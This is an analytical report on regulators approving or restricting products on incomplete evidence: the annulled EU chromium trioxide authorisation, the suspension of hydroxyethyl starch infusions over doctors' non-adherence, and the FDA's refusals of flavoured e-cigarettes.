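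### One application for more than 1,500 sites

Lanxess Deutschland and several other companies applied together in 2015. REACH allows a supplier to apply on behalf of its whole supply chain, so small plating firms do not have to prepare their own applications. The Court's judgment, reprinted in the Danish law reporter MRF (2023), describes how much evidence the group had.

The application covered six broad uses. For functional chrome plating, which makes parts harder and more resistant to wear, the applicants estimated 1,590 sites in the EU. Their exposure data came from 23 companies in seven countries, less than 2% of the total. They estimated another 374 sites for surface treatment in aerospace and 515 for surface treatment in other industries, such as construction and car making. Their measurements for these uses came from 11 companies, mainly in western Europe.

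ECHA's risk committee published its opinions in September 2016. It criticised the small number of measurements, but its main concern was that the applicants had not clearly linked the exposure figures to working conditions and mitigations at particular sites. Plating shops differ in building design, the amount and frequency of plating, the degree of automation, the size of the parts, and whether the bath has extraction equipment. Without these details, the committee could not tell whether a low reading was due to good extraction or a light workload. The applicants therefore had some evidence about exposure but very little about whether their mitigations reduced it.

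In aerospace, workers also spray, roll and brush the chemical onto parts. One worker may do several of these tasks, and the applicants could not fully assess the combined exposure.

The applicants calculated exposure in plating at 2 micrograms of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre of air, but some of the available data exceeded this figure. The committee refused to endorse this level as safe.

### Why the Commission approved it anyway

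Despite these gaps, the socio-economic committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. It put a monetary value on a worst-case estimate of the harm to health and compared it with the social cost of the jobs that would be lost without chromium trioxide. For the plating and surface treatment uses, the cost of the lost jobs alone clearly exceeded that of the harm to health.

The European Parliament objected to the Commission's first draft in March 2019, mainly because the applicants had left out so much information. The Commission responded by excluding functional plating with a decorative character. It approved the other five uses on 18 December 2020.

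The Commission acknowledged "significant" uncertainty about workers' exposure and tried to address it by attaching conditions to the authorisation. The companies holding it had to write exposure scenarios for each kind of task, describing the mitigations and the resulting exposure. Their customers had to apply those mitigations, monitor exposure and emissions, and send the results to ECHA, so that the authorisation holders could check the scenarios against real measurements. The EPA had done something similar in 2018, when it renewed dicamba's approval on condition that the manufacturers submit new studies.

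Approving a product on incomplete data is arguably reasonable if the missing data could not change the decision. Suppose the jobs are worth ten times the estimated harm to health, and harm rises in proportion to exposure. The harm would then outweigh the benefit only if real exposure were more than ten times the estimate. The Commission could say that it had allowed for the uncertainty by assuming the worst.

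But a worst-case estimate is only useful if the true figure is unlikely to be worse. The applicants had no measurements from about 98% of the plating sites, and the risk committee had found readings above the applicants' central figure. Comparing benefits with harm also doesn't show whether the chemical is necessary at all, which REACH requires regulators to consider.

### The Court's reasoning on exposure

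The Parliament sued in March 2021, challenging the approvals for functional plating, both kinds of surface treatment, and the mixing of chemicals for those uses. It did not challenge the approval for treating tin-plated steel. On 20 April 2023, in Case C-144/21, the Court of Justice ruled in the Parliament's favour on both exposure and alternatives.

The Court accepted that every scientific assessment involves some uncertainty. Before granting an authorisation, however, the Commission must examine enough solid and reliable information to conclude that the remaining uncertainty is negligible. Neither the Commission nor the risk committee had called the uncertainty negligible, and the Commission's decision described it as significant. The Court found that the exposure data were not representative, reliable or complete.

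The Commission argued that nobody could expect applicants to measure more than 1,500 sites. The Court agreed that requiring data from every site would defeat the purpose of joint applications. But it held that the burden of proof can't shrink as an application grows, because the applicants who wanted the broadest permission would then need the least evidence per site. That would be unfair to smaller applicants and weaken the protection of health.

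Broad applications are also harder to refuse. If the Commission turns down one plating firm, that firm and its customers have to adapt, but turning down the supplier of over a thousand firms could disrupt whole industries at once. The Commission can therefore face strong pressure to approve a very broad application even when the evidence is thin.

The Commission next argued that its decision made workers safer. The exposure levels in the application were 2 micrograms for plating and surface treatment and 0.5 for mixing, a fifth and a twentieth of the EU workplace limit at the time. The Court pointed out that the risk committee had not accepted the 2-microgram figure. Even if exposure was below the limit, the applicants had to provide a proper assessment of the remaining risk.

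The Commission also relied on the monitoring conditions. The Court accepted that such conditions might reduce exposure, but held that the Commission must verify that an application meets the legal test before granting permission. Measurements collected later cannot make up for an inadequate assessment at the time of the decision.

If a regulator can always ask for missing evidence after approval, an applicant has little reason to gather it beforehand. By the time the applicant supplies it, customers may depend on the permission, as farmers came to depend on dicamba.

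### The Court's reasoning on alternatives

The socio-economic committee had concluded that there was generally no suitable alternative to chromium trioxide. But the uses were so broad that the committee could not rule out that companies had already replaced the chemical in some cases, or soon could. The applicants said their application did not cover cases where substitution was already possible, but they did not specify which ones.

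The Commission tried to solve this by limiting approval to uses that needed at least one "key functionality" of chromium trioxide. For functional plating, these included hardness, thickness, and resistance to wear and corrosion. The Court found that this did not really limit the approval, because the list seemed to cover everything the chemical does in these uses and set no level of performance. Almost any plated part needs some hardness, and another coating might be hard enough. Each user could decide how much hardness it required and, in effect, whether an alternative existed, which REACH leaves to the Commission alone.

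The Commission should have foreseen the annulment. In March 2019, a lower court annulled its approval of two lead-based pigments, which it had granted on condition that users supply information about alternatives. The Parliament cited that judgment when it objected to the draft chromium trioxide approval. In *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021), issued two months after the chromium trioxide approval, the Court of Justice held that the Commission had failed to verify that no alternative to the pigments was available. It also rejected the view that a substitute must perform as well as the original in every respect, since that would block most substitution.

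In its defence, the Commission warned that assessing each user or product separately could require thousands or even millions of assessments. It argued that ECHA would not have the capacity, and would end up regulating a few substances in great detail while companies switched to less familiar ones with less data. The Court did not accept this as a reason to relax the test, but the Commission was partly right about the practical problem, because ECHA soon had more applications than it could handle.

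### What counts as representative at an unmeasured site

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), a question-and-answer document for companies, explains how the Commission will apply the judgment. Exposure data must be representative of every site in an application, but the applicant does not have to measure exposure at every site. For a site without data, it must make clear that working conditions and mitigations are "sufficiently similar" to those at the sites it measured.

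Measurements from an automated line with good extraction could therefore support an application for other automated lines with similar extraction, but not one for a workshop where people dip parts by hand in an open bath.

Similarity matters because little can be learned about a varied group from a small sample. Suppose the 23 plating companies had been a random sample of one site each, and all of them had kept exposure below 2 micrograms. If 12% of all sites exceeded that level, the chance of drawing 23 sites below it would still be about 5%, so the results could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that roughly 190 of the 1,590 sites exceeded it. The actual evidence was weaker, since some readings did exceed the level and nothing suggests that the applicants chose the companies at random. Applicants can learn more from each measurement by sorting sites into groups with similar equipment,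 provided that the sites in each group really are alike.

The Commission takes a similar approach to alternatives. Applicants may group products that need the same performance, but they must state and justify the level required. The Commission no longer accepts vague descriptions such as "for demanding sectors". A company that says its customers would reject a substitute also needs solid evidence.

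The Commission has not defined "sufficiently similar" with a number or a list of features. An applicant that knows little about its customers' workshops will struggle to show that they are similar, so the new standard probably favours applications from single companies or small groups that know their own sites.

### The users stayed and the conditions lapsed

An immediate annulment would have removed the mitigations and monitoring that the approval required, so the Court kept the approval's effects in place for up to a year, until 20 April 2024. The Commission did not make a new decision in time.

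Without a decision, the 2015 application was pending again, and the transitional rule let the companies it covered keep using chromium trioxide. But the conditions and monitoring duties in the annulled approval lapsed, along with users' duty to notify ECHA that they relied on the approval.

| Period | Why covered users could continue | Did the approval's conditions apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 to December 2020 | Their application was pending | No, there was no approval yet |
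| December 2020 to April 2023 | The Commission had approved it | Yes |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | The Court kept the annulled approval in effect | Yes |
| From 20 April 2024 | Their application was pending again | No |

The uses in the court case never had to stop. The Parliament won on both of its arguments, and the immediate legal result was less protection for workers than under the approval it had challenged. EU workplace law still gave them general protection, but its exposure limit had been five times the level in the plating application. The European Commission notes that in an earlier case a company voluntarily kept at least some of the conditions of its authorisation after a court annulled it. Some platers may have done the same, but REACH didn't require them to.

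The Court's one-year limit gave the Commission a deadline but put little pressure on the companies, since a missed deadline freed them from duties and did them no harm. The Court could have kept the conditions in force until the Commission decided again, but an approval it had just found unlawful might then have lasted for years. It would be better for the law to attach basic conditions to transitional use, so that a company never has more freedom while its application is pending than after it is approved.

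Refusing the original application, by contrast, would now force most of the covered users to stop until the Commission approves their new applications. Two groups that include these users had already filed reports to renew their permission, but the reports became void as renewals in April 2024. The Commission treats them as new applications, filed after the deadline for transitional protection. The prospect of halting these uses gives the Commission a reason to wait, and while it waits, the uses continue without the conditions.

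In May 2025, more than a year after the Court's deadline, the Commission still had not replaced the annulled decision. It needed to draft a new one and win the support of a qualified majority of member states. The chromium trioxide authorisations it published in notices in February and spring 2026 (European Commission, 2026) each cover a single company, so they do not settle the original application.

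### Twelve other applications and a growing backlog

The Commission checked its other pending applications and found 12 that did not comply with the judgment. All 12 had incomplete analyses of alternatives, usually because the applicant had not justified the performance it needed. The Commission asked for the missing information and planned to decide only after the socio-economic committee had assessed it, as the Court requires.

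The Commission was more lenient with authorisations it had already granted. Nobody had challenged these in court within the two-month limit, so they remained valid. The Commission could have reopened them but chose to wait until they expired or came up for renewal.

*Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, an open letter from ClientEarth and the campaign group ChemSec, called the annulled approval "the tip of the iceberg" and accused the Commission of having been lenient from the start. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, but the 12 deficient applications support their criticism about alternatives. Those applications do not show that poor exposure data was equally common.

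Many companies have applied on their own, and these narrower applications are easier to judge. For example, the European Commission (2026) allowed one French company to use chromium trioxide until July 2030 to prepare small plastic items for plating in the cosmetics industry. In another case, which the Commission decided in 2024, the risk committee found the mitigations "appropriate and effective" but had moderate concerns about workers who take samples from the bath by hand.

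Even a narrow application can leave doubts about mitigations. In a draft decision on another company, the European Commission reports that the committee also used the words "appropriate and effective", despite its concern that the company had not tested whether respirators fitted its workers. Poor fit was one reason the EPA did not count protective equipment in its own chemical evaluations. It is hard to see how the committee could be confident in the respirators without a fit test, unless other measures already kept exposure low.

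Separate applications also take up far more of the committees' time. According to Freyr Solutions' *European Commission (EC) Advanced Restriction of Chromium(VI) Substances under REACH Regulation*, the Commission believed that an unexpectedly large number of applications had overwhelmed the committees and that the delays were undermining the protection of health. The committees were still working through applications in March 2026, when they agreed 11 draft opinions, all about hexavalent chromium, according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026).

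### The move to an EU-wide restriction

In September 2023, five months after the judgment, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction, a single set of rules for everyone who uses these substances. ECHA widened the proposal in 2024 and included barium chromate, which was not on the authorisation list, so that companies could not switch to it (Freyr Solutions, *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Advances REACH Restriction Proposal for Certain Chromium(VI) Substances*).

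The socio-economic committee's draft opinion of June 2026 covered 13 hexavalent chromium compounds. The consultation was due to end on 17 August, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026) reports that ECHA has since sent the committees' final opinion to the Commission. The restriction would limit workers' exposure and emissions to the environment. The risk committee wanted stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed. The socio-economic committee preferred the more ambitious of two options it considered proportionate, and thought anything stricter would probably cost too much for the benefit.

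The Commission and the member states still have to decide. The Commission is considering letting companies with valid authorisations keep their existing conditions for about 18 months after the restriction takes effect, according to EcoMundo's *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH*.

Under a restriction, the regulator would set a limit that each workshop has to meet, rather than predict from a few workshops whether ventilation and respirators will work in a thousand others. This suits an industry in which sites vary so much, and it would end the odd situation in which a pending application brings fewer duties than an approved one. But a company that met the limit would probably no longer have to show that it needed chromium trioxide, so the pressure to find a substitute could weaken. National inspectors would also have to check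 exposure at well over a thousand sites, most of which the original applicants never measured.

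## Hydroxyethyl starch, a medicine suspended after its restrictions were not followed

The European Commission approved chromium trioxide before it had measurements, but European regulators did get them for hydroxyethyl starch (HES), a fluid that hospitals drip into patients who have lost blood. They twice made the manufacturers study whether doctors followed the restrictions on the drug, and both times many doctors did not. The regulators tightened the restrictions after the first result, and the Commission ordered a suspension after the second, but the drug stayed on the market in Germany and Poland.

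### What the infusion does, and whom it harms

A patient who bleeds heavily needs fluid to keep the blood circulating. *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market*, a public statement by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes two kinds that doctors can use besides blood products. Crystalloids, such as saline, contain only small molecules, while colloids contain large ones, such as starch. Doctors need less colloid than crystalloid to restore the same volume. Whether patients end up better off is uncertain, and in 2018 the agency's safety committee called the benefits "modest".

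The evidence of harm is much stronger. Three large randomised trials, VISEP (2008), 6S (2012) and CHEST (2012), compared HES with crystalloids. According to EMA's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022), VISEP and 6S linked HES to more deaths within 90 days among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All three trials found more kidney damage in patients with sepsis or critical illness, and more patients given HES needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys. Doctors replace lost fluid to prevent kidney failure and death, but HES was causing both in these patients.

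### 2013: restrictions and compulsory studies

The German medicines agency, BfArM, asked for a European review after the trials. The safety committee recommended suspending the drug, as *Recommendation to Suspend Marketing Authorisations for HES Solutions* reported. It later chose restrictions instead, after considering new information and the companies' commitments to further studies and safety measures, according to HospiMedica's *Use of hydroxyethyl starch solutions to be discontinued in most patients*. The United Kingdom suspended the drug's licences in June 2013, as *Hydroxyethyl starch intravenous infusion* (2013) records, and had the remaining stock recalled.

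Elsewhere in the EU, doctors could now use HES only for low blood volume caused by sudden blood loss, and only if crystalloids alone were not enough. The new rules forbade it for critically ill patients, usually those in intensive care, and for patients with sepsis, burns or impaired kidneys.

The companies also had to run two new trials, PHOENICS in planned surgery and TETHYS in injured patients, and to study whether doctors followed the restrictions. These effectiveness studies were conditions of the permission to sell the medicine, and the FDA had no power to impose such conditions on American companies at the time.

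The 2017 results covered 11 countries. EMA's *Scientific conclusions and CMDh's detailed explanation on the scientific grounds for differences* reports that, of the patients who received HES, about 9% were critically ill, 5% to 8% had impaired kidneys and 3% to 4% had sepsis. Between 1.5 and 2 million people in the EU received the drug each year. If the hospitals in the studies were typical, 45,000 to 80,000 of them had sepsis and received it against the rules.

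### 2018: two proposals to suspend, and a training programme instead

Sweden, which was considering suspending HES itself, triggered an urgent review in October 2017. In January 2018 the safety committee recommended an EU-wide suspension, and the coordination group of national medicines regulators agreed by a majority. Some governments then raised new questions, and the Commission sent the case back.

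The committee had to consider whether suspending HES would leave patients without a drug they needed. Eight member states thought it would, while fifteen and Norway expected no unmet need. The European Society of Anaesthesiology wanted to keep HES for patients whom crystalloids could not stabilise, but its Scandinavian counterparts supported suspension. In May the committee again recommended suspension. It had considered limiting supply to accredited hospitals but thought this was unlikely to work, because some doctors were deliberately breaking the rules.

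In June the coordination group changed its mind. It thought the claim of deliberate choice was poorly supported, and it was more confident than the committee that hospitals could run an accreditation scheme. The companies would deliver HES only to hospitals where everyone expected to prescribe or administer it had been trained. The bags would carry a warning, and doctors would get another letter.

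This was a stricter deferral than the FDA's. The group required a new effectiveness study focused on doctors' prescribing decisions, with a baseline and the same main outcomes in every country. The companies had to deliver the report within 24 months of the Commission's decision, so the regulators would have to reconsider the question using new evidence.

### What the final study found

Researchers reviewed the charts of 1,851 patients treated between May 2019 and September 2020 at 32 accredited hospitals in nine countries. They compared 1,863 prescriptions with the official product information and could judge 97% of them. Overall, 23.9% broke at least one restriction (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 26.0%).

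| Country | Hospitals | Prescriptions | Outside the permitted use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 10 | 660 | 5.7% |
| France | 6 | 305 | 39.9% |
| Spain | 3 | 255 | Under 20% |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 224 | Under 20% |
| Hungary | 3 | 121 | Under 20% |
| Belgium | 2 | 119 | 94.1% |
| Poland | 1 | 81 | 25.9% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 60 | 85.0% |
| Italy | 2 | 38 | 81.6% |

The overall rate depends heavily on this mix of countries. Germany supplied over a third of the prescriptions and had the lowest rate. Weighting every country equally would give an average between 37% and 44%. Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands together supplied 28% of the prescriptions but roughly 70% of the violations. The safety committee thought the study represented the main uses of HES in the EU, though it could not tell whether the French and Italian hospitals were typical of their countries.

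The kind of violation matters more than the total. Doctors gave 18.85% of the prescriptions for a purpose outside the permitted one, and 6.55% to patients for whom the drug was forbidden. Only 0.16% broke the limits on dose and duration. (Some prescriptions broke more than one rule.)

Most of the Belgian violations were of the first kind. At one hospital, all 60 prescriptions were for a vascular complication of anaesthesia, and at the other, 42 of 59 were for caesarean sections. The Dutch hospital used HES mainly in heart surgery. Doctors broke the rules in all these cases, but the large trials had found harm in other kinds of patients.

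The more worrying figure, 6.55%, represents 122 prescriptions, including 66 for critically ill patients, 41 for patients with impaired kidneys and 18 for patients with sepsis. The sepsis patients came from ten hospitals in six countries, so the practice was not limited to Belgium. Seven of the 18 had at least one other condition that ruled out the drug.

The study measured adherence and did not count deaths or kidney failures. This weakness matters less here than it did for the FDA's opioid programmes, because randomised trials had already shown that HES harms these patients.

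### Whether the doctors knew the rules

The committee concluded that ignorance could not explain the results. Every hospital in the study had trained its staff in order to be accredited. The companies' own follow-up research found that forbidden use was part of one Belgian hospital's standard treatment protocol. Five Belgian hospitals confirmed giving HES to prevent low blood pressure during caesareans, and two Dutch hospitals confirmed using it in heart surgery. In Belgium and the Netherlands, violations were more common than in the earlier studies, despite the training.

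The committee's other argument was weaker. It reasoned that because doctors followed the limits on dose and duration almost perfectly, they must have known about the restrictions and chosen which ones to obey. But the median patient received 500 millilitres, a standard bag, in about 35 minutes, so doctors may have stayed within the limits by giving one bag out of habit. In 2018 the national regulators had drawn the opposite conclusion from similarly good adherence to the dose limits, arguing that information was reaching doctors and that more of it would help.

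Deliberate choice is a convincing explanation where a hospital wrote the use into its protocol, but a less certain one for the patients with sepsis. The committee had noted in 2018 that a patient who properly receives HES for bleeding can become septic or critically ill soon afterwards, and that doctors cannot identify these patients in advance. Some doctors may also have misjudged a patient in an emergency. More training would not obviously solve these problems either.

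### Why the committee rejected more measures and another study

The companies offered to revise the training, repeat it every year with a test, and renew each department's accreditation annually. Heads of department would sign a stronger commitment, and pharmacists would get a list of the departments they could supply. The committee replied that these measures would not change the behaviour of doctors who already knew the rules, and that added complexity might lead to more violations.

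Three days before the committee's decision, the companies proposed a different scheme, in which hospitals in the four countries with the highest rates would enter each patient's details in a database and the companies would supply only hospitals with violation rates below 20%. The committee objected that hospitals would enter the data after treatment, too late to protect the patient, and that the companies had not examined whether the scheme was practical. It also worried about extra paperwork in emergency care.

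The committee seems to have dismissed the database too quickly, although these objections are fair and a limit of 20% is lenient for a drug that can kill. The database was the only proposal that gave doctors who knew the rules a reason to follow them, because their hospital could lose its supply. It might have protected later patients, though not the one whose data revealed a violation.

The companies also pointed out that doctors had reported only nine suspected side effects between 2019 and March 2021, none of them fatal. The committee gave this little weight. A patient in intensive care receives many treatments at once, and the kidneys may fail some time after the infusion, so a doctor may never connect the failure to the infusion. The committee also found eight recent publications unpersuasive. Six were small trials. One of the two reviews of surgical patients found no general difference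 in kidney function, but it found more acute kidney injury when starch was compared with crystalloids.

A new study had been part of the compromise in 2018, but this time the committee doubted that another would produce meaningful results. The companies expected the number of accredited hospitals to shrink further, and few hospitals were interested in taking part. Without meaningful results, it would be impossible to find out whether future patients were receiving the drug properly. The European committee counted the prospect of an uninformative study in favour of suspension, whereas the FDA had responded to uninformative assessments by asking for new ones.

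### Improvement or remaining harm

On 10 February 2022 a majority of the committee recommended suspension, but nine members dissented. They pointed out that 23.9% of use was now outside the permitted terms, compared with 69% to 77.5% in earlier studies, and that the restrictions had worked well in some countries. They expected the companies' new proposals to reduce violations further. They also argued that a single short infusion carried little risk to the kidneys, and that suspension could leave some patients with severe blood loss without a treatment they needed.

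The improvement was real as far as anyone can tell, and it extended to the patients most at risk.

| Patients who should not have received HES | Studies assessed in 2017 | Study of 2019–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critically ill | About 9% | 3.5% |
| Impaired kidneys | 5% to 8% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis | 3% to 4% | 1.0% |

Some of the fall may come from differences between the hospitals studied, and the committee warned against comparing the studies too closely. But fewer patients were receiving the drug overall. Fresenius Kabi, by far the larger supplier, estimated 678,684 patients in 2020. At the rates in the final study, about 6,600 of them would have had sepsis, compared with at least 45,000 a year before. All these figures are rough, but an error large enough to cancel the improvement seems very unlikely.

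The same calculation also supports the majority's position. At a violation rate of 6.55%, about 44,000 of Fresenius Kabi's patients in a single year would have been in groups for whom the drug was forbidden, and they were in danger however many others had been five years earlier.

The harm that remains is a better test than improvement of whether a product should stay on sale. Under EU law, the decision depends on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks now, and a test based on improvement would favour products that started out badly. A company that cut violations from 75% to 25% would pass, while one whose rate had always been 20% would have no improvement to show. Improvement is still useful evidence of what further measures might achieve. For hydroxyethyl starch that evidence was mixed, because the average violation rate had fallen but the rates in Belgium and the Netherlands had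 risen.

But the committee did not quantify the remaining harm or the benefit to be weighed against it. For each prescription to a patient in a forbidden group, the study found about 12 that followed all the rules. Ignoring prescriptions that were only outside the permitted purpose, the drug would therefore do more good than harm if the average benefit to a properly treated patient was more than a twelfth of the average harm to a patient in a forbidden group. It is hard to see how HES could meet that condition if the benefit is a slightly smaller volume of fluid and the harm includes death, but it might if the drug sometimes saves a bleeding patient whom crystalloids cannot stabilise. The majority and the nine dissenters disagreed partly about how the benefit compares with the harm, which the effectiveness study could not settle.

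The dissenters' point about short infusions was weaker. The committee could not find a dose low enough to be safe for vulnerable patients, and trials had shown harm at doses within the current limits.

The committee accepted that perfect adherence was unrealistic and wanted violations to be "proportionate" to the danger, but it named no acceptable rate. The regulators could have agreed on one in 2018, when they ordered the study, so that they and the companies knew beforehand what would count as failure.

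### How the suspension worked out

The Commission ordered the suspension on 24 May 2022. To have it lifted, a company had to provide robust evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks in a relevant group of patients, together with measures that could protect those at higher risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.5.2022* (2022) allowed a member state to delay the suspension for up to 18 months if it considered this necessary for public health. A state that did so had to enforce and monitor the 2018 measures, and the company had to stop supplying any hospital found not to follow them. This last condition resembles the companies' rejected proposal, but lacks the database that would have identified those hospitals.

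Germany and Poland both used the exception, and neither suspended the drug. In June 2023, before the deadline, Fresenius Kabi applied to change its authorisations to meet the Commission's condition. Germany led a joint assessment and gave a favourable opinion on 5 November, according to a notice from the Polish regulator URPL, *Informacja Prezesa Urzędu z dnia 22 grudnia 2023 r. w sprawie pozwoleń* (2023). On 24 November, 18 months after the Commission's decision, the German agency, BfArM, announced that it would not order the suspension of Fresenius Kabi's products. The other manufacturer in the study, B. Braun, had given up its authorisations, as BfArM's *Hydroxyethyl-starch containing Medicines* (2023) notes.

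The new evidence came from the two trials that regulators had ordered in 2013, which Fresenius Kabi summarised in a letter to German doctors, *Hydroxyethylstärke (HES)-haltige Infusionslösungen* (2023). In PHOENICS, HES was no worse than a crystalloid for surgical patients' kidneys, survival or serious complications, within the margin the trial allowed. TETHYS reached a similar result for injured patients, but with much less certainty. Depending on which patients the analysis included, the trial could not rule out that HES doubled or quadrupled the risk of death or kidney failure.

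Both trials tested HES in patients who were allowed to have it, so they helped with the first half of the Commission's condition but did not show whether doctors would withhold the drug from everyone else. To ensure that they would, the German agency relied on yearly compulsory training with a test, a revised commitment from heads of department, written confirmation from pharmacists of which departments they supply, and the removal of the text about caesareans from the product information. The safety committee had considered nearly the same measures in February 2022 and judged them unlikely to be effective enough. The letter announces no new study of whether doctors comply.

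The German regulator had a better case than most, since only 5.7% of German prescriptions did not follow the restrictions. Poland accepted the same package, though its rate was 25.9%, based on data from a single hospital.

Fresenius Kabi Austria and 14 other manufacturers also sued the Commission on 1 July 2022 (Case T-416/22). Official Journal of the European Union's *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 1 lipca 2022 r* (2022) lists their four arguments: that there were no legal grounds for suspension, that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle, that the measure was disproportionate, and that the decision contradicted itself. On proportionality, they argued that misuse by some doctors should not end proper use by others, especially when no new danger had come to light. It is unclear how the case ended, but the decision still stood in December 2023, when the Polish regulator was applying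 it.

Regulators had no way to stop the misuse without stopping sales, which weakens the companies' third argument. They had tried warnings, letters, training and accreditation, but about one prescription in 15 still went to a patient whom the drug could seriously harm. In October 2025, EMA's *List of nationally authorised medicinal products* (2025) still included HES infusions in Germany, Poland, Hungary and Romania.

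## Flavoured e-cigarettes, refused by default until one maker tested its age lock

Hospitals kept using hydroxyethyl starch during the nine years European regulators took to order its suspension. US law, by contrast, bans the sale of any new tobacco product until its maker has made a case for it to the FDA. The FDA kept drug safety programmes running without proof that they worked, but it has used this law to refuse more than a million flavoured e-cigarettes. In the first wave of refusals, it did not read the makers' plans for keeping the products away from minors, because no such plan had yet been good enough. It first authorised fruit flavours in May 2026, after one maker built an age lock into its device and tested it.

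### What the maker has to show

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 applies to every tobacco product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), a ruling on the FDA's refusal of two companies' applications, explains that the agency must refuse an application unless the maker shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It must consider the whole population, including the chance that existing users will stop using tobacco and that other people will start. It can rely on well-controlled studies or other valid scientific evidence that it finds sufficient.

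With e-cigarettes, these two effects conflict. An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour and produces no tar, so a smoker who switches completely will probably be better off. A teenager who has never smoked gets only addiction and health risks. *The Battle over Flavor* (Petrikovsky and Hull, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which almost 88% of school pupils who vaped chose a flavour other than tobacco, most often fruit.

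The FDA therefore requires makers of flavoured products to show that the flavour helps adult smokers quit or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette does, usually with a randomised trial or a study that follows the same users over time. If a mango e-cigarette gets no more smokers off cigarettes than a tobacco-flavoured one, it has no added benefit to outweigh the harm of attracting more teenagers. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol e-cigarettes but no sweet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025).

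The FDA extended the rule to e-cigarettes in 2016, which made nearly every e-cigarette on sale illegal, but it put off enforcement to give makers time to apply. A federal court eventually set an application deadline of 9 September 2020. More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products.

### The plans that the FDA called critical and did not read

Before the deadline, the FDA repeatedly urged companies to submit marketing plans setting out how they would restrict sales. In a 2019 proposed rule, it called these plans "critical" to its review. It suggested measures such as screening retailers, checking buyers' ages, using mystery shoppers and limiting how much one person could buy. But in 2020 it warned that, in its experience, age checks and sales controls would not be enough to stop young people from using the products.

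The FDA began its refusals in August 2021 with 55,000 products from three makers. The first wave eventually covered about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. The applicants included Triton, the trading name of Wages and White Lion Investments, and Vapetasia, which made liquids for refillable devices in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They had offered age verification by an outside firm, limits on quantity and compliance checks by retailers. Their scientific evidence included a review of existing research and, from Vapetasia, a one-off survey of adult users. The FDA found no reliable evidence in the applications that the flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour would.

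The agency then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate the companies' marketing plans. It accepted that strong enough measures could in theory offset flavours' appeal to young people, but said no plan it had seen had done so.

The time saved was probably modest. A company has little reason to write a separate plan for each flavour, so the 1.2 million products may have had only a few hundred plans between them. The FDA's lawyers later told a court that staff had looked at summaries of the plans, but the judges dismissed this as a justification invented after the fact.

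### What the Supreme Court upheld and what it sent back

National Law Review reports that five appeals courts had sided with the FDA on the refusals, while the Eleventh and Fifth Circuits had ruled against it because it had not read the plans. In January 2024, the full Fifth Circuit accused the agency of sending makers on "a wild goose chase" in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*.

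On 2 April 2025, a unanimous Supreme Court set that judgment aside. The companies' main complaint was that the FDA had acted contrary to what it had told them. The Court rejected that complaint as it applied to the kind of scientific evidence the agency demanded, the comparison with tobacco flavours, and the decision to treat liquids for refillable devices as strictly as cartridges. It thought the FDA's guidance showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance", but the FDA had never promised in that guidance that weaker evidence would be enough.

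The Court did not decide whether the FDA could leave the plans unread, because the agency had stopped contesting the Fifth Circuit's finding that this was an error and argued only that the error was harmless. In its brief, FDA (2024) argued that ignoring a plan makes no difference if the plan repeats measures the agency has already considered and rejected. It noted that it had later read very similar plans from other makers and refused those products too.

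The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to make the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court considered this too strict, because a new decision is also pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the old one. It also had doubts about the FDA's position, which, taken to its extreme, would let courts uphold a flawed decision whenever they thought the agency would have reached the same result without the flaw. The Court sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* notes that the Court gave little guidance on how to answer it.

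In June 2025, the companies asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear new arguments about the plans and whether the FDA should have set its requirements through formal rulemaking, according to Mealey's *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025). The court does not seem to have ruled on either issue in their case by early December 2026.

In a similar case in June 2026, the court upheld the refusal of menthol products made by VDX Distro. This time the FDA had read the marketing plan and explained that the plan contained nothing new and would not stop young people from getting the products, as Petrikovsky and Hull report. In August, however, the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) overturned refusals in seven joined cases. The judges found that the FDA had turned the comparison with tobacco flavours into a binding rule without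 first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), the companies' own lawyers at Keller and Heckman acknowledge that the ruling concerns procedure. The FDA can still consider comparative evidence, and none of the products gained permission.

### When a regulator may presume that a class of mitigation fails

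The FDA had in effect presumed that restrictions on sales and advertising, as a class, were too weak to make up for missing evidence of benefit. It had a stronger legal basis for this presumption than the EPA had when it gave no credit for respirators, because the tobacco law requires the applicant to prove its case. An applicant therefore loses when evidence is missing, but the regulator still isn't entitled to ignore evidence that the applicant has submitted.

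The FDA had good grounds for scepticism. Sales restrictions only work up to the moment of purchase. Once an adult has bought an e-cigarette, the shop's age check, however strict, can't stop a 15-year-old from using it. The failure of earlier plans was therefore good evidence that another plan of the same kind would fail.

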